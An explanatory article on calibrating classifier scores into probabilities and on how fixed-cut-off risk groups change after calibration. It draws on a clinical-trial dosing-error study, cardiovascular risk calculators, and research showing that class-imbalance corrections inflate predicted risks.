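# Probability calibration and risk groups built from classifier scores

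## What are a classifier's score, a calibrated probability and a risk group?

Probability calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the rates at which the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives a set of patients a 5% risk of dying within a month, it is calibrated for them when about 5 in 100 die in that time. Statisticians call the predicted outcome the event, whether it is a death, a loan default or a live birth after fertility treatment. Calibration matters most where people turn the probabilities into labels, as when hospitals sort patients into low, moderate and high risk, or lenders sort borrowers in a similar way. Most people take "low risk" to mean that the event is rare in that group, and they are right only if the probabilities behind the label are calibrated.

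In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, each stated as a percentage, with the number of times it then rained. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey for machine learning researchers, reprints the table. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%. That is 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. The survey also quotes the UK Met Office, which explains that over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them. One dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was miscalibrated, because nobody can check calibration on a single case.

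Medical researchers later took up the idea for prognosis, and machine learning researchers applied it to classifiers in general. *h-calibration* (2025), a machine learning paper on correcting classifier scores, cites work on weather ensembles, medical risk scores and credit-card fraud.

### Raw scores and probabilities

A classifier takes the known facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words of an email, and returns a raw score, a number that should be higher for cases more likely to have the event. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but that range alone does not make it a probability.

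Classifiers compute their scores in different ways. A decision tree assigns each case to a leaf and returns the share of past cases in that leaf that had the event, according to the manual of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistics language R. This score is an event rate, but only among the cases used to build the tree. A neural network's output depends on its learned weights and on the functions its designers chose for its layers. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and measures how far each case lies from it and on which side. This distance can be any number, so a squashing function must map it to the range from 0 to 1. That mapping alone does not ensure that cases with a score of 0.8 have the event 80% of the time.

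Calibration is exactly that missing property. In symbols, a classifier is calibrated if

P(event | score = s) = s for every s between 0 and 1.

The vertical bar means "given". Among all cases with score s, the share that have the event (their observed event rate) must equal s. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to each score separately, so a model can be calibrated at 7.5% and badly miscalibrated at 30%.

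### Ranking is a separate matter

Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

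The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but the model's recommendation would then be against advanced surgery for a woman at extremely high risk.

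The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 0.7 adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* (1950) because earlier scoring methods encouraged forecasters to hedge and publish something other than what they believed. Under the Brier score, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

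Brier counted rain and no rain separately, so the original score runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used today. In the paper's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster with no skill who put the chance at 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain followed no more than half the time even when the forecast chance was 80% or higher, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

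A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 100 have the event, so the base rate (the share of all cases that have the event) is 10%. Three models score these cases.

| Model | Scores | AUC | Events predicted | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 for the 100 cases with the event, 0.02 for the other 900 | 1.00 | 22 | 0.093 |
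| B | 0.10 for everyone | 0.50 | 100 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.02 for 700 cases (14 events), 0.13 for 200 (26 events), 0.60 for 100 (60 events) | 0.86 | 100 | 0.060 |

Model A ranks the cases perfectly, but its probabilities add up to 22 expected events, while 100 occur. A rule that calls every score under 5% "low risk" would put all 1,000 cases in the low-risk group, including the 100 that are certain to have the event. Model B is perfectly calibrated: it gives every case a score of 0.10, and 10% of the cases have the event. But because every score is the same, the model is useless for distinguishing between cases.

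Model A is the better starting point, although model B has a slightly better Brier score. Replacing model A's 0.02 with 0 and its 0.04 with 1 reduces its Brier score to zero, while no relabelling can make model B rank the cases. Model C is calibrated at each of its three scores and also separates the cases, though imperfectly. Brier scores are comparable only on the same cases, because the score achievable without skill depends on the base rate. Giving everyone the base rate yields a Brier score of 0.09 when that rate is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%.

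Real models differ in the same way. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients almost equally well. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206.

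### Odds and logits

Statisticians often correct scores on the logit scale. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 has odds of 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, or 1 to 9. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 0.11 = −2.2. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0.9 has a logit of +2.2.

The logit scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, so the two steps are about equally long on this scale. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up the effects of its predictors on the logit scale. The calibration intercept and calibration slope, two common summaries of miscalibration, also use this scale. The intercept shows whether the risks are too high or too low overall, and the slope shows whether they are too extreme or too moderate.

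### How people form risk groups

A risk group is a set of cases that have scores between two cut-offs and are given the same label. There are three usual ways to set the cut-offs, and they require the score to have quite different properties.

One way to set the cut-offs between risk groups is to fix them in advance as probabilities. In 2013 two American heart associations recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. A cut-off like this comes from weighing the benefit of treatment against its harm, and it makes sense only if about 7.5% of people with a predicted risk of 7.5% develop the disease within ten years. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that the risk calculator published with the guideline substantially overestimates risk, which would lead doctors who use it to treat too many people.

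Another way to form risk groups is to rank the cases by score and cut them into groups of equal size, such as thirds (tertiles) or tenths (deciles). *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer*, a review, describes this as the preferred method when clinicians have no agreed cut-offs. According to the review, equal-sized groups are just as arbitrary as equal intervals of the score, but equal intervals can leave very few patients in the extreme groups. Some researchers deliberately make the outer groups smaller. *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* uses cut-offs at the 16th, 50th and 84th centiles of a Rotterdam dataset and labels the groups Good, Fairly good, Fairly poor and Poor.

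Ranking cases doesn't require calibration, so risk group labels based on rank don't correspond to a fixed level of risk. For example, a model might rank 1,000 cases perfectly, with the top third labelled "high risk". If the base rate is 10%, those 333 cases include all 100 events, and their observed event rate is 30%. If the base rate is 1%, they include all 10 events, and the rate is 3%.

The remaining way is to choose the cut-off that reaches a target, often a negative predictive value of 99%, which means that 99% of the cases labelled low risk do not have the event. An analyst sorts past cases by score and raises the cut-off while at least 99% of the cases below it are free of the event. Model C cannot reach this target with its lowest score, because 14 of the 700 cases with that score had the event, which gives a value of 98%. Van Calster and colleagues report that ADNEX, with a 10% cut-off,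 put 316 women in the low-risk group, 20 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its negative predictive value was 94%, in a sample where 49% of the tumours were malignant.

A target of this kind ties the label to an observed event rate, at least in the data used to set the cut-off, whatever the scale of the raw score. The target is also easy to reach when the event is rare. If 1% of people have the event, calling everyone low risk gives a negative predictive value of 99% without any model.

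Grouping hides the differences between cases in the same group, however the groups are formed. With a cut-off at 5%, patients with predicted risks of 0.5% and 4.9% get the same label. Readers often cannot tell what range a label covers. The review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found many groups marked only low, medium or high, with no figures, and recommends reporting the predicted risks beside the names.

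### How much calibration a group needs

"Calibrated" can mean several things, some much stricter than others. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues define four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, and a model that meets one level also meets the ones before it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate over all cases, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives 500 cases a risk of 2% and another 500 a risk of 18%, and the true rates are 7% and 13%. The model predicts 100 events and 100 occur, but the first group, labelled "under 5%", has an event rate of 7%.

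Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of predicted risks by requiring a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This rules out risks that are too extreme or too moderate overall, but a straight line on the logit scale can miss a curved relationship. In a simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster and colleagues fitted a model that included a skewed biomarker without the log transformation it needed. The intercept and slope were perfect on those data, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk showed visible miscalibration.

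Moderate calibration, the formula given earlier, means that among cases with the same predicted risk, the observed event rate equals that risk. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of predictor values, so a predicted risk of 10% must be right for smokers over sixty as well as for everyone else with that prediction. Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian. Even in a simulation with four predictors of three values each (81 combinations) and the correct type of model, the results came close only with 10 million patients to fit the model and another 10 million to test it.

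A risk group with a stated range, such as 5% to 10%, needs scores calibrated at the moderate level. If the event rate at every score equals that score, a group's observed event rate equals its average score, which falls within the group's range. Strictly, it is enough for the average score to match the event rate within each group, but the mean and weak levels don't guarantee even that. The strong level matters for individuals, because a group can have exactly its stated rate and still include people whose real risks are far apart.

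Van Calster and colleagues prove that acting on a moderately calibrated model also does no worse, on average, than treating everyone or treating no one. They measure this by net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts needless ones weighted by the odds of the cut-off. Model B, which gives everyone 10%, meets this standard too, because using it always means treating everyone or no one. Useful risk groups therefore need discrimination as well.

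Published studies often use the term "calibrated" more loosely than these definitions allow. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint replacement surgery, notes that several studies give evidence only of mean calibration but describe it in terms that imply a stronger level.

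## What happens to risk groups when the scores are calibrated?

Calibration gives each case a new score. If the cut-offs stay the same, some cases move to a different risk group, and a group can become several times larger or smaller even though the model ranks the cases exactly as before. A study of dosing errors in clinical trials illustrates this with risk groups from three models, before and after calibration.

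### The dosing-error study

In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which trials would report many dosing errors, using only information available before a trial begins, such as its phase, number of sites and written design summary. They used 42,112 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. Each trial had tested an intervention, ended, and posted results that included a list of adverse events.

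The event is a high rate of dosing errors. A team of pharmacology experts picked out the adverse-event terms that describe overdoses, underdoses and similar mistakes. A trial has the event if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is above 0.01%. With the Wilson interval used here, one reported error is enough in any trial with fewer than about 1,700 participants at risk, so for most trials a "high rate" means little more than at least one reported error. The event occurs in 4.62% of the trials, though according to the paper, under-reporting may have hidden others.

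The trials were sorted by completion date, with the earliest 70% used for training, the next 15% for validation and the latest 15% for testing. Sorting by start date was considered first, but it would have left too many short, small trials in the validation and test sets, because long trials that began recently have not finished and so cannot be in the data. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *ct-dosing-errors*, lists 29,478 training trials, 6,316 validation trials and 6,318 test trials. *Automated Detection of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trial Narratives* (AL-Smadi, 2026), which describes a different model trained on the same data, reports 1,352, 285 and 310 events in these sets, respectively. The base rate was therefore 4.5% in the validation set and 4.9% in the test set.

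Hêche and colleagues trained two models and combined them by taking a weighted average of their scores. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, used the categories and numbers. ClinicalModernBERT, a language model for clinical text, used the written descriptions.

The authors calibrated the scores of the text model and the combined model with Platt scaling, and those of XGBoost with isotonic regression. Both methods learn a map from raw scores to probabilities by comparing scores with known outcomes. The authors learned each map from the validation trials alone and applied it unchanged to the test trials. They also used the validation trials to choose XGBoost's settings and the weights of the average.

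The authors fixed the cut-offs in advance at 2%, 5% and 10%, roughly 0.5, 1 and 2 times the base rate. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, a paper on medical risk models, suggests the same multiples for fields without their own cut-offs. It also recommends at least four groups, so that the cases in each have similar risks.

### The combined model's groups

The combined model sorted the 6,318 test trials as follows.

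| Group | Raw scores: trials | Events | Event rate | Calibrated scores: trials | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 2%) | 401 | 0 | 0.00% | 3,547 | 22 | 0.62% |
| Moderate (2% to 5%) | 1,773 | 6 | 0.34% | 948 | 26 | 2.74% |
| High (5% to 10%) | 953 | 8 | 0.84% | 738 | 58 | 7.86% |
| Very high (10% or more) | 3,191 | 296 | 9.28% | 1,085 | 204 | 18.80% |

With the raw scores, only the "low" label was accurate. Between 5% and 10% of trials labelled "high" should have had the event, but fewer than 1% did. The event rate in the "very high" group was 9.28%, just below the 10% minimum for that group. With the calibrated scores, all four event rates lie within the stated ranges. This is a fairly loose test, because the ranges are wide and the top one extends to 100%.

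Calibration left the AUC at 0.862 and lowered the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.041. Predicting the base rate of 4.9% for every test trial would have scored 0.047, so the raw scores did almost twice as badly as a constant prediction, although they ranked the trials well. The calibrated scores did only a little better than the constant, because most of the Brier score for a rare event comes from uncertainty that the model cannot remove.

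The Brier score can be split to show where the improvement came from. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive a family of such splits. For a yes-or-no event, one of them is

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)],

where S is the score, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), C is the event rate among cases with that score, and E means the average over all cases. The first term on the right measures miscalibration. The other depends only on how well the score separates cases, and an order-preserving map that keeps different scores different leaves it unchanged. The whole drop of 0.049 in the combined model's Brier score must therefore have come from the miscalibration term, which was at least that large to begin with. Its square root is 0.22, so the raw scores missed the event rates by at least 22 percentage points in a typical (root-mean-square) case.

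### Which trials moved

Platt scaling keeps the trials in the same order as long as higher raw scores go with more events, as they did here, so the group sizes are enough to work out which trials changed groups.

The raw cut-offs put the 3,127 lowest-scoring test trials in the low, moderate and high groups (401 + 1,773 + 953) and the other 3,191 in the very high group. Calibration keeps the trials in the same order, but the low group now includes the lowest 3,547. It therefore contains all the trials from the three lower raw groups, plus the 420 lowest-ranked trials from the raw very high group. The rest of the raw very high group fills the other three calibrated groups.

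| New label of the 3,191 trials that were "very high" | Trials | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 420 | 8 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 948 | 26 | 2.7% |
| High | 738 | 58 | 7.9% |
| Very high | 1,085 | 204 | 18.8% |

Calibration moved 4,832 trials, about three in four, to a lower risk group and none to a higher one. The other 1,486 kept their label, including the 401 that were already low and 1,085 that stayed very high.

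*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends tables of this kind for comparing two models. It also warns that analysts should check whether the changes in group are accurate, not just count them. Here the changes were accurate. The 420 trials that dropped from "very high" to "low" had an event rate of 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, as one would expect of the riskiest trials in the new low group. That rate is uncertain, though, because it is based on only 8 events.

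### Did the raw groups collapse?

Hêche and colleagues credit calibration with avoiding "collapse into a single dominant class". If they mean that calibration spread the trials more evenly, their figures for the combined model don't support it. After calibration, the largest group's share of the trials rose from 51% to 56%, and the chance that two randomly drawn trials had the same label rose from 36% to 38%.

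An even spread across the risk groups isn't a sign of good prediction either. A model that could foresee every event would put 6,008 of the 6,318 test trials (95%) in the low group and the other 310 in the very high group. A model that gave every trial the base rate of 4.9%, as model B did with its base rate of 10%, would call all the trials "moderate", and calibration can't prevent a model from putting every trial in one group.

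The raw groups did have a fault at the risky end. The very high group held half of all the trials and 296 of the 310 events. A reviewer checking the protocols of "very high" trials would have had to read 3,191, and about ten in eleven of them would not have had the event. After calibration, the same label covers 1,085 trials, of which 204 have the event. If the reviewer also read the high group, they would read 1,823 trials, 29% of all trials, and find 262 events, 85% of all events.

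The calibrated groups show less detail at the safe end. The raw labels split the safest half of the trials into three groups, with event rates of 0%, 0.34% and 0.84%, while the calibrated labels put them all in one. This makes sense if the purpose is to send reviewers where errors are likely. Someone looking for trials that need almost no oversight might find the raw split more useful, but could separate those trials by adding a cut-off at, say, 0.5% on the calibrated scale.

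"Collapse" is a fair word for raw labels that lump together trials with very different risks, as "very high" did here with event rates from 1.9% to 18.8%, but not for a group that is merely large.

### A model whose scores piled up in "low"

The combined model and XGBoost gave most trials raw scores that were much too high, while the text model's raw scores were wrong in a different way. The table shows the number of test trials in each risk group for each model, with the event rate in brackets.

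| Model | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, raw | 79 (0.00%) | 1,311 (0.08%) | 1,252 (0.64%) | 3,676 (8.19%) |
| XGBoost, calibrated | 3,422 (0.64%) | 896 (2.68%) | 975 (8.10%) | 1,025 (18.05%) |
| Text model, raw | 4,002 (0.83%) | 391 (4.35%) | 253 (3.95%) | 1,672 (14.95%) |
| Text model, calibrated | 3,741 (0.64%) | 853 (3.87%) | 520 (7.88%) | 1,204 (17.61%) |
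| Combined, raw | 401 (0.00%) | 1,773 (0.34%) | 953 (0.84%) | 3,191 (9.28%) |
| Combined, calibrated | 3,547 (0.62%) | 948 (2.74%) | 738 (7.86%) | 1,085 (18.80%) |

Before calibration, the text model put 4,002 trials (63%) in the low group and few in the two middle groups. The event rate in its raw "high" group was 3.95%, below that group's 5% lower cutoff and slightly below the rate in the "moderate" group. The high group had only 10 events and the moderate group 17, so the reversed order could easily be due to chance.

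The same tracing by rank shows that calibration moved 261 of the text model's trials up from low to moderate, 201 down from high to moderate, and 468 down from very high to high. The model's raw scores were therefore too low for many safe trials and too high for many risky ones. In total, 930 trials (15%) changed label, compared with 76% for the combined model.

By the Brier score, however, the text model's raw probabilities were about as bad as the combined model's (0.092 against 0.090), and calibration improved them about as much, to 0.042. The two measures differ because a risk group depends only on which side of a cut-off a score falls. A trial with a raw score of 0.9 and a true risk of 20% is correctly labelled "very high" but still adds a lot to the Brier score. Labels that look right are therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

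Both of the original models learned from data in which the authors had given events extra weight, which inflated the scores of many trials.

### An increasing map only moves the cut-offs

These shifts follow a general rule. Let g be the map from raw scores to calibrated scores, and suppose it is strictly increasing, so that a higher raw score always gives a higher calibrated score. Then g has an inverse, g⁻¹, which is also increasing. For any case with raw score s and any cut-off t in the range of g,

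g(s) ≥ t exactly when s ≥ g⁻¹(t).

Applying g⁻¹ to both sides of the first inequality gives the second, and applying g to the second gives the first. Cutting the calibrated scores at t therefore selects the same cases as cutting the raw scores at g⁻¹(t).

As an invented example, suppose a model's raw scores are too high and dividing their odds by 5 calibrates them. The calibrated cut-offs of 2%, 5% and 10% then correspond to raw scores of 0.09, 0.21 and 0.36. For instance, a calibrated risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, so the raw score has odds of 5 to 19, which is a score of 0.21. A case with a raw score of 0.30 has a calibrated risk of 7.9%, which is "high", but an analyst who cuts the raw scores at 10% would label it "very high". Cutting the raw scores at 0.09, 0.21 and 0.36 gives every case the same label as cutting the calibrated risks at 2%, 5% and 10%.

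Calibration changes only the risk groups whose cut-offs are fixed probabilities. Groups formed by rank stay the same. The 1,085 test trials with the highest raw scores also have the highest calibrated scores, so either ranking selects the same 204 events. A sponsor with the staff to review 1,085 protocols could choose them by the combined model's raw scores and would gain nothing by calibrating.

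A heart study illustrates the rule with one cut-off. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts pump too weakly. They tested it on 4,092 patients at three sites that had contributed no training data. The raw scores averaged 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. Platt scaling lowered the average to 8.6% and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.061.

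The cut-off for flagging a patient was a raw score of 0.45. Moving it to the equivalent point on the calibrated scale left the same patients flagged, so the model still identified 81.2% of those with the condition and cleared 81.0% of those without it.

Ozek and colleagues report a calibration intercept of −2.01. Lowering the logit of 0.45 by 2.01 gives a risk of about 10%, which is the equivalent cutoff for the calibrated scores. A doctor who read a raw score of 0.45 as nearly even odds of disease would have greatly overestimated the risk. Keeping the cutoff at 0.45 after calibration would also have been a mistake, since only patients with raw scores above roughly 0.86 would have reached it.

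The rule also means that choosing a better cut-off can bring some of the improvements people expect from changing the model. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compares logistic regression models trained on the original data with models trained on data rebalanced to contain a larger share of events. Rebalancing improved the balance between correctly identifying events and non-events, but shifting the original model's cut-off gave similar results. Rebalancing did not raise the AUC, and it made the predicted probabilities far too high.

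The rule needs a small change for isotonic regression, because its map is a step function with flat stretches. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that for any non-decreasing map, each cut-off on the new scale still corresponds to some cut-off on the raw scale. However, a cut-off on the raw scale may have no equivalent on the new one. If raw scores from 0.20 to 0.30 all become 4%, no cut-off on the new scale can separate a case at 0.21 from one at 0.29. The AUC can also change slightly, depending on how the analyst counts ties. For XGBoost in the dosing-error study, it stayed at 0.848 to three decimal places.

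### What calibration adds

If moving the cut-offs gives the same groups as calibrating the scores, an analyst could keep the raw scores and move the cut-offs instead. But the analyst can find g⁻¹(5%), the raw score that corresponds to a 5% risk, only by comparing past scores with past outcomes, which amounts to calibrating the model at a single point. This is a reasonable shortcut for a system with one fixed cut-off, but if the cut-off changes to 4%, the analyst has to go back to the outcome data.

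With a calibrated score, people can choose the cut-offs before they see any scores. Hêche and colleagues derived cut-offs of 2%, 5% and 10% from the base rate alone, and the same cut-offs then worked for three quite different models. People can justify a cut-off by weighing the harm of a missed event against the burden of a needless review, regardless of how a particular model spreads its scores. Each label also corresponds to a range of probabilities, so a "high" trial in Hêche and colleagues' scheme has a 5% to 10% chance of the event.

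Calibration also makes it possible to compare models using the same cut-offs. With raw scores, the three models in the dosing-error study put 79, 4,002 and 401 trials in the low group. After calibration, the numbers are 3,422, 3,741 and 3,547. The very high groups contain 1,025, 1,204 and 1,085 trials, with event rates between 17.6% and 18.8%. Most of the original difference in group sizes came from the raw scores being on different scales. The models may still put different trials in each group, even though the group sizes are similar.

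A cut-off on an uncalibrated scale has to be reported with its results. AL-Smadi reports that a model with an AUC of 0.8725 on the same test trials found 187 of the 310 events at a cut-off of 0.15, and 21.4% of the trials it flagged had the event. It found 152 events at 0.20 and 81 at 0.3744. These figures help in choosing among the three cut-offs. But the model was trained with each event counting about 21 times as much as a non-event, so a score of 0.15 does not necessarily mean a 15% risk. Readers also can't tell from the number whether 0.15 is stricter or looser than the 10% cut-off of Hêche and colleagues.

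### When the ranking changes as well

The rule about cut-offs holds only when a single increasing map applies to every case. A new model usually ranks cases differently from the one it replaces, and then no cut-off on the new scale exactly reproduces the old groups.

The 2018 American cholesterol guideline kept the 2013 version's 7.5% cut-off and its calculator, which tended to overestimate risk. The 2026 version introduced a new calculator, PREVENT, and lowered the cut-off for its strongest recommendation to 5%. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to health survey data from 24,199 people, chosen to represent the US population. The median ten-year risk was 6.0% with the old calculator and 2.5% with the new one.

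Diao and colleagues estimate that using the new PREVENT calculator with the old 7.5% cut-off would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group who take statins or should be offered them. Lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back about 7.4 million, which left the group 3.0 million smaller than before. A new cut-off can restore the group's size without restoring the same members, because PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function, so it ranks people differently. If it had only rescaled the old risks, some cut-off would have restored the original group exactly. The share of adults in the group fell more among Black adults (4.3 percentage points) than among white adults (1.5 points). Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old calculator gave Black adults a higher baseline risk.

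The ranking can also change when an analyst calibrates two models before averaging them, because calibration stretches each model's scores by a different amount and so changes how much each model counts in the average. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that the average of two calibrated scores is usually not calibrated. Suppose the base rate is 5% and two models, using unrelated evidence, each give a trial a risk of 20%. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they multiply the odds by about 22.6. That gives a risk of 54%, while the average of the two scores is still 20%. A combined score therefore needs its own calibration map, like the one Hêche and colleagues fitted to theirs.

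## Why do uncalibrated scores pile up in one group?

Raw scores pile up in one risk group when a model overestimates or underestimates nearly every risk, or when it spreads its estimates too widely or too narrowly. In the dosing-error study, half of the combined model's raw scores fell in the "very high" group, and 63% of the text model's fell in "low". The calibration intercept measures a shift in all the risks, and the calibration slope measures whether their spread is wrong.

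### Measuring the shift and the spread

To estimate either number, an analyst needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not learn from. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* defines both through logistic regressions of the outcome on the logit of the raw score s. The calibration intercept is the a in

logit P(event) = a + logit(s).

The regression fixes the coefficient of logit(s) at 1, so it can only raise or lower all the risks together. The fitted intercept a is the value that makes the corrected risks add up to the observed number of events. An intercept of 0 therefore means the raw scores already add up to that number. An intercept of −2 means the odds calculated from the raw scores are about e² = 7.4 times too high.

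The calibration slope is the b in

logit P(event) = a′ + b × logit(s).

Here the regression can also stretch the scores apart or squeeze them together. A slope of 1 means the spread is right. A slope below 1 means the raw scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Suppose 500 cases have a true risk of 3% and another 500 have a true risk of 20%. Four models rank them equally well. The labels come from cut-offs at 2%, 5% and 10%.

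| Model | Score of the 3% cases | Score of the 20% cases | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 3% (moderate) | 20% (very high) | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted | 38% (very high) | 83% (very high) | −3.0 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 0.45% (low) | 23% (very high) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 6.5% (high) | 16.5% (very high) | 0 | 2 |

The shifted model puts all 1,000 cases in one group. The overconfident and timid models predict the right total number of events, so their intercepts are 0, but they still mislabel the 3% cases. In a population with many different risk levels, an overconfident model pushes cases towards the lowest and highest groups, and a timid model clusters them around the base rate.

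### How extra weight on events shifts every risk

When events are rare, a model can classify most cases correctly by giving every case a score near 0. Developers often respond by making events count for more during training. They may give each event a weight w, often the number of non-events per event, which is about 20 if the base rate is 4.6%. They may also discard non-events at random (undersampling), copy events (oversampling), or create artificial events between real ones with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique.

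The effect of a weight follows from simple counting. Take n cases that look alike to the model and have a true risk p. Among them are np events and n(1 − p) non-events. If each event counts w times, the events make up this share of the total:

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

A model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives these cases the score p′. The odds p′/(1 − p′) equal w × p/(1 − p), so the weight multiplies the odds by w. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, credits this result to Elkan. Keeping only one in every w non-events, or making w copies of each event, has the same effect.

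Weighting the positive class by w adds ln w to every case's predicted log-odds. The calibration intercept should then be −ln w, which is −3.0 for a weight of 20, and the slope should stay at 1.

| True risk | 0.1% | 0.55% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2% | 10% | 17% | 29% | 51% | 69% | 83% |

An analyst who labels raw scores above 10% "very high" gives that label to every case with a true risk above 0.55%, only about an eighth of the base rate. Only cases with a true risk below 0.1% count as "low". XGBoost's raw scores in the dosing-error study fit this arithmetic fairly well. With a weight of 20, trials with raw scores of 2% to 5% should have true risks of 0.10% to 0.26%, and those scoring 5% to 10% should have true risks of 0.26% to 0.55%. The observed event rates were 0.08% and 0.64%, based on only 1 and 8 events.

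If each event is weighted by the number of non-events per event, a case whose true risk equals the base rate scores 50%. Every case with above-average risk then scores above 50%, however rare the event is. Scores also shift upward without any weighting when a model is trained where the event is common and used where it is rare.

### How large the shifts are

The formula can be checked directly against the simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They cover 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario, the researchers fitted logistic regression models to 2,000 simulated datasets, with and without balancing the data to equal numbers of events and non-events, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases.

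Without balancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, they were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula gives −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for these three rates. An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds are 90 times too high.

The same researchers built models to tell malignant from benign ovarian tumours, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women. The predictors were age, tumour size and the number of small growths (papillary structures) in the tumour. In the 2,695 women used for training, 19% of the tumours were malignant, so the formula gives an intercept of −1.44. On the other 674 women, the balanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, while the unbalanced models had intercepts of 0.05 and 0.06. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model.

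Many medical researchers now use models more flexible than logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios and compared six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost. They trained each algorithm on the original data and on data balanced in four ways.

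With an event rate of 20%, every balancing method produced risks that were too high, except in random forests trained on copied events. With an event rate of 2%, only models trained without any correction had intercepts centred on zero, so their risks were not systematically shifted. However, there were so few events that their calibration curves still varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next.

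Results on real patient data are similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain those models on balanced data and change nothing else. Balancing raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, while the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The next table compares some of their intercepts with the formula's value, −ln w.

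| Task and model | Event rate | Formula | Original data | Under-sampling | Copied events | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

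In all four tasks, undersampling produces about the shift that the formula gives. Copying events or using SMOTE does the same for logistic regression, but can produce a much smaller shift in flexible models.

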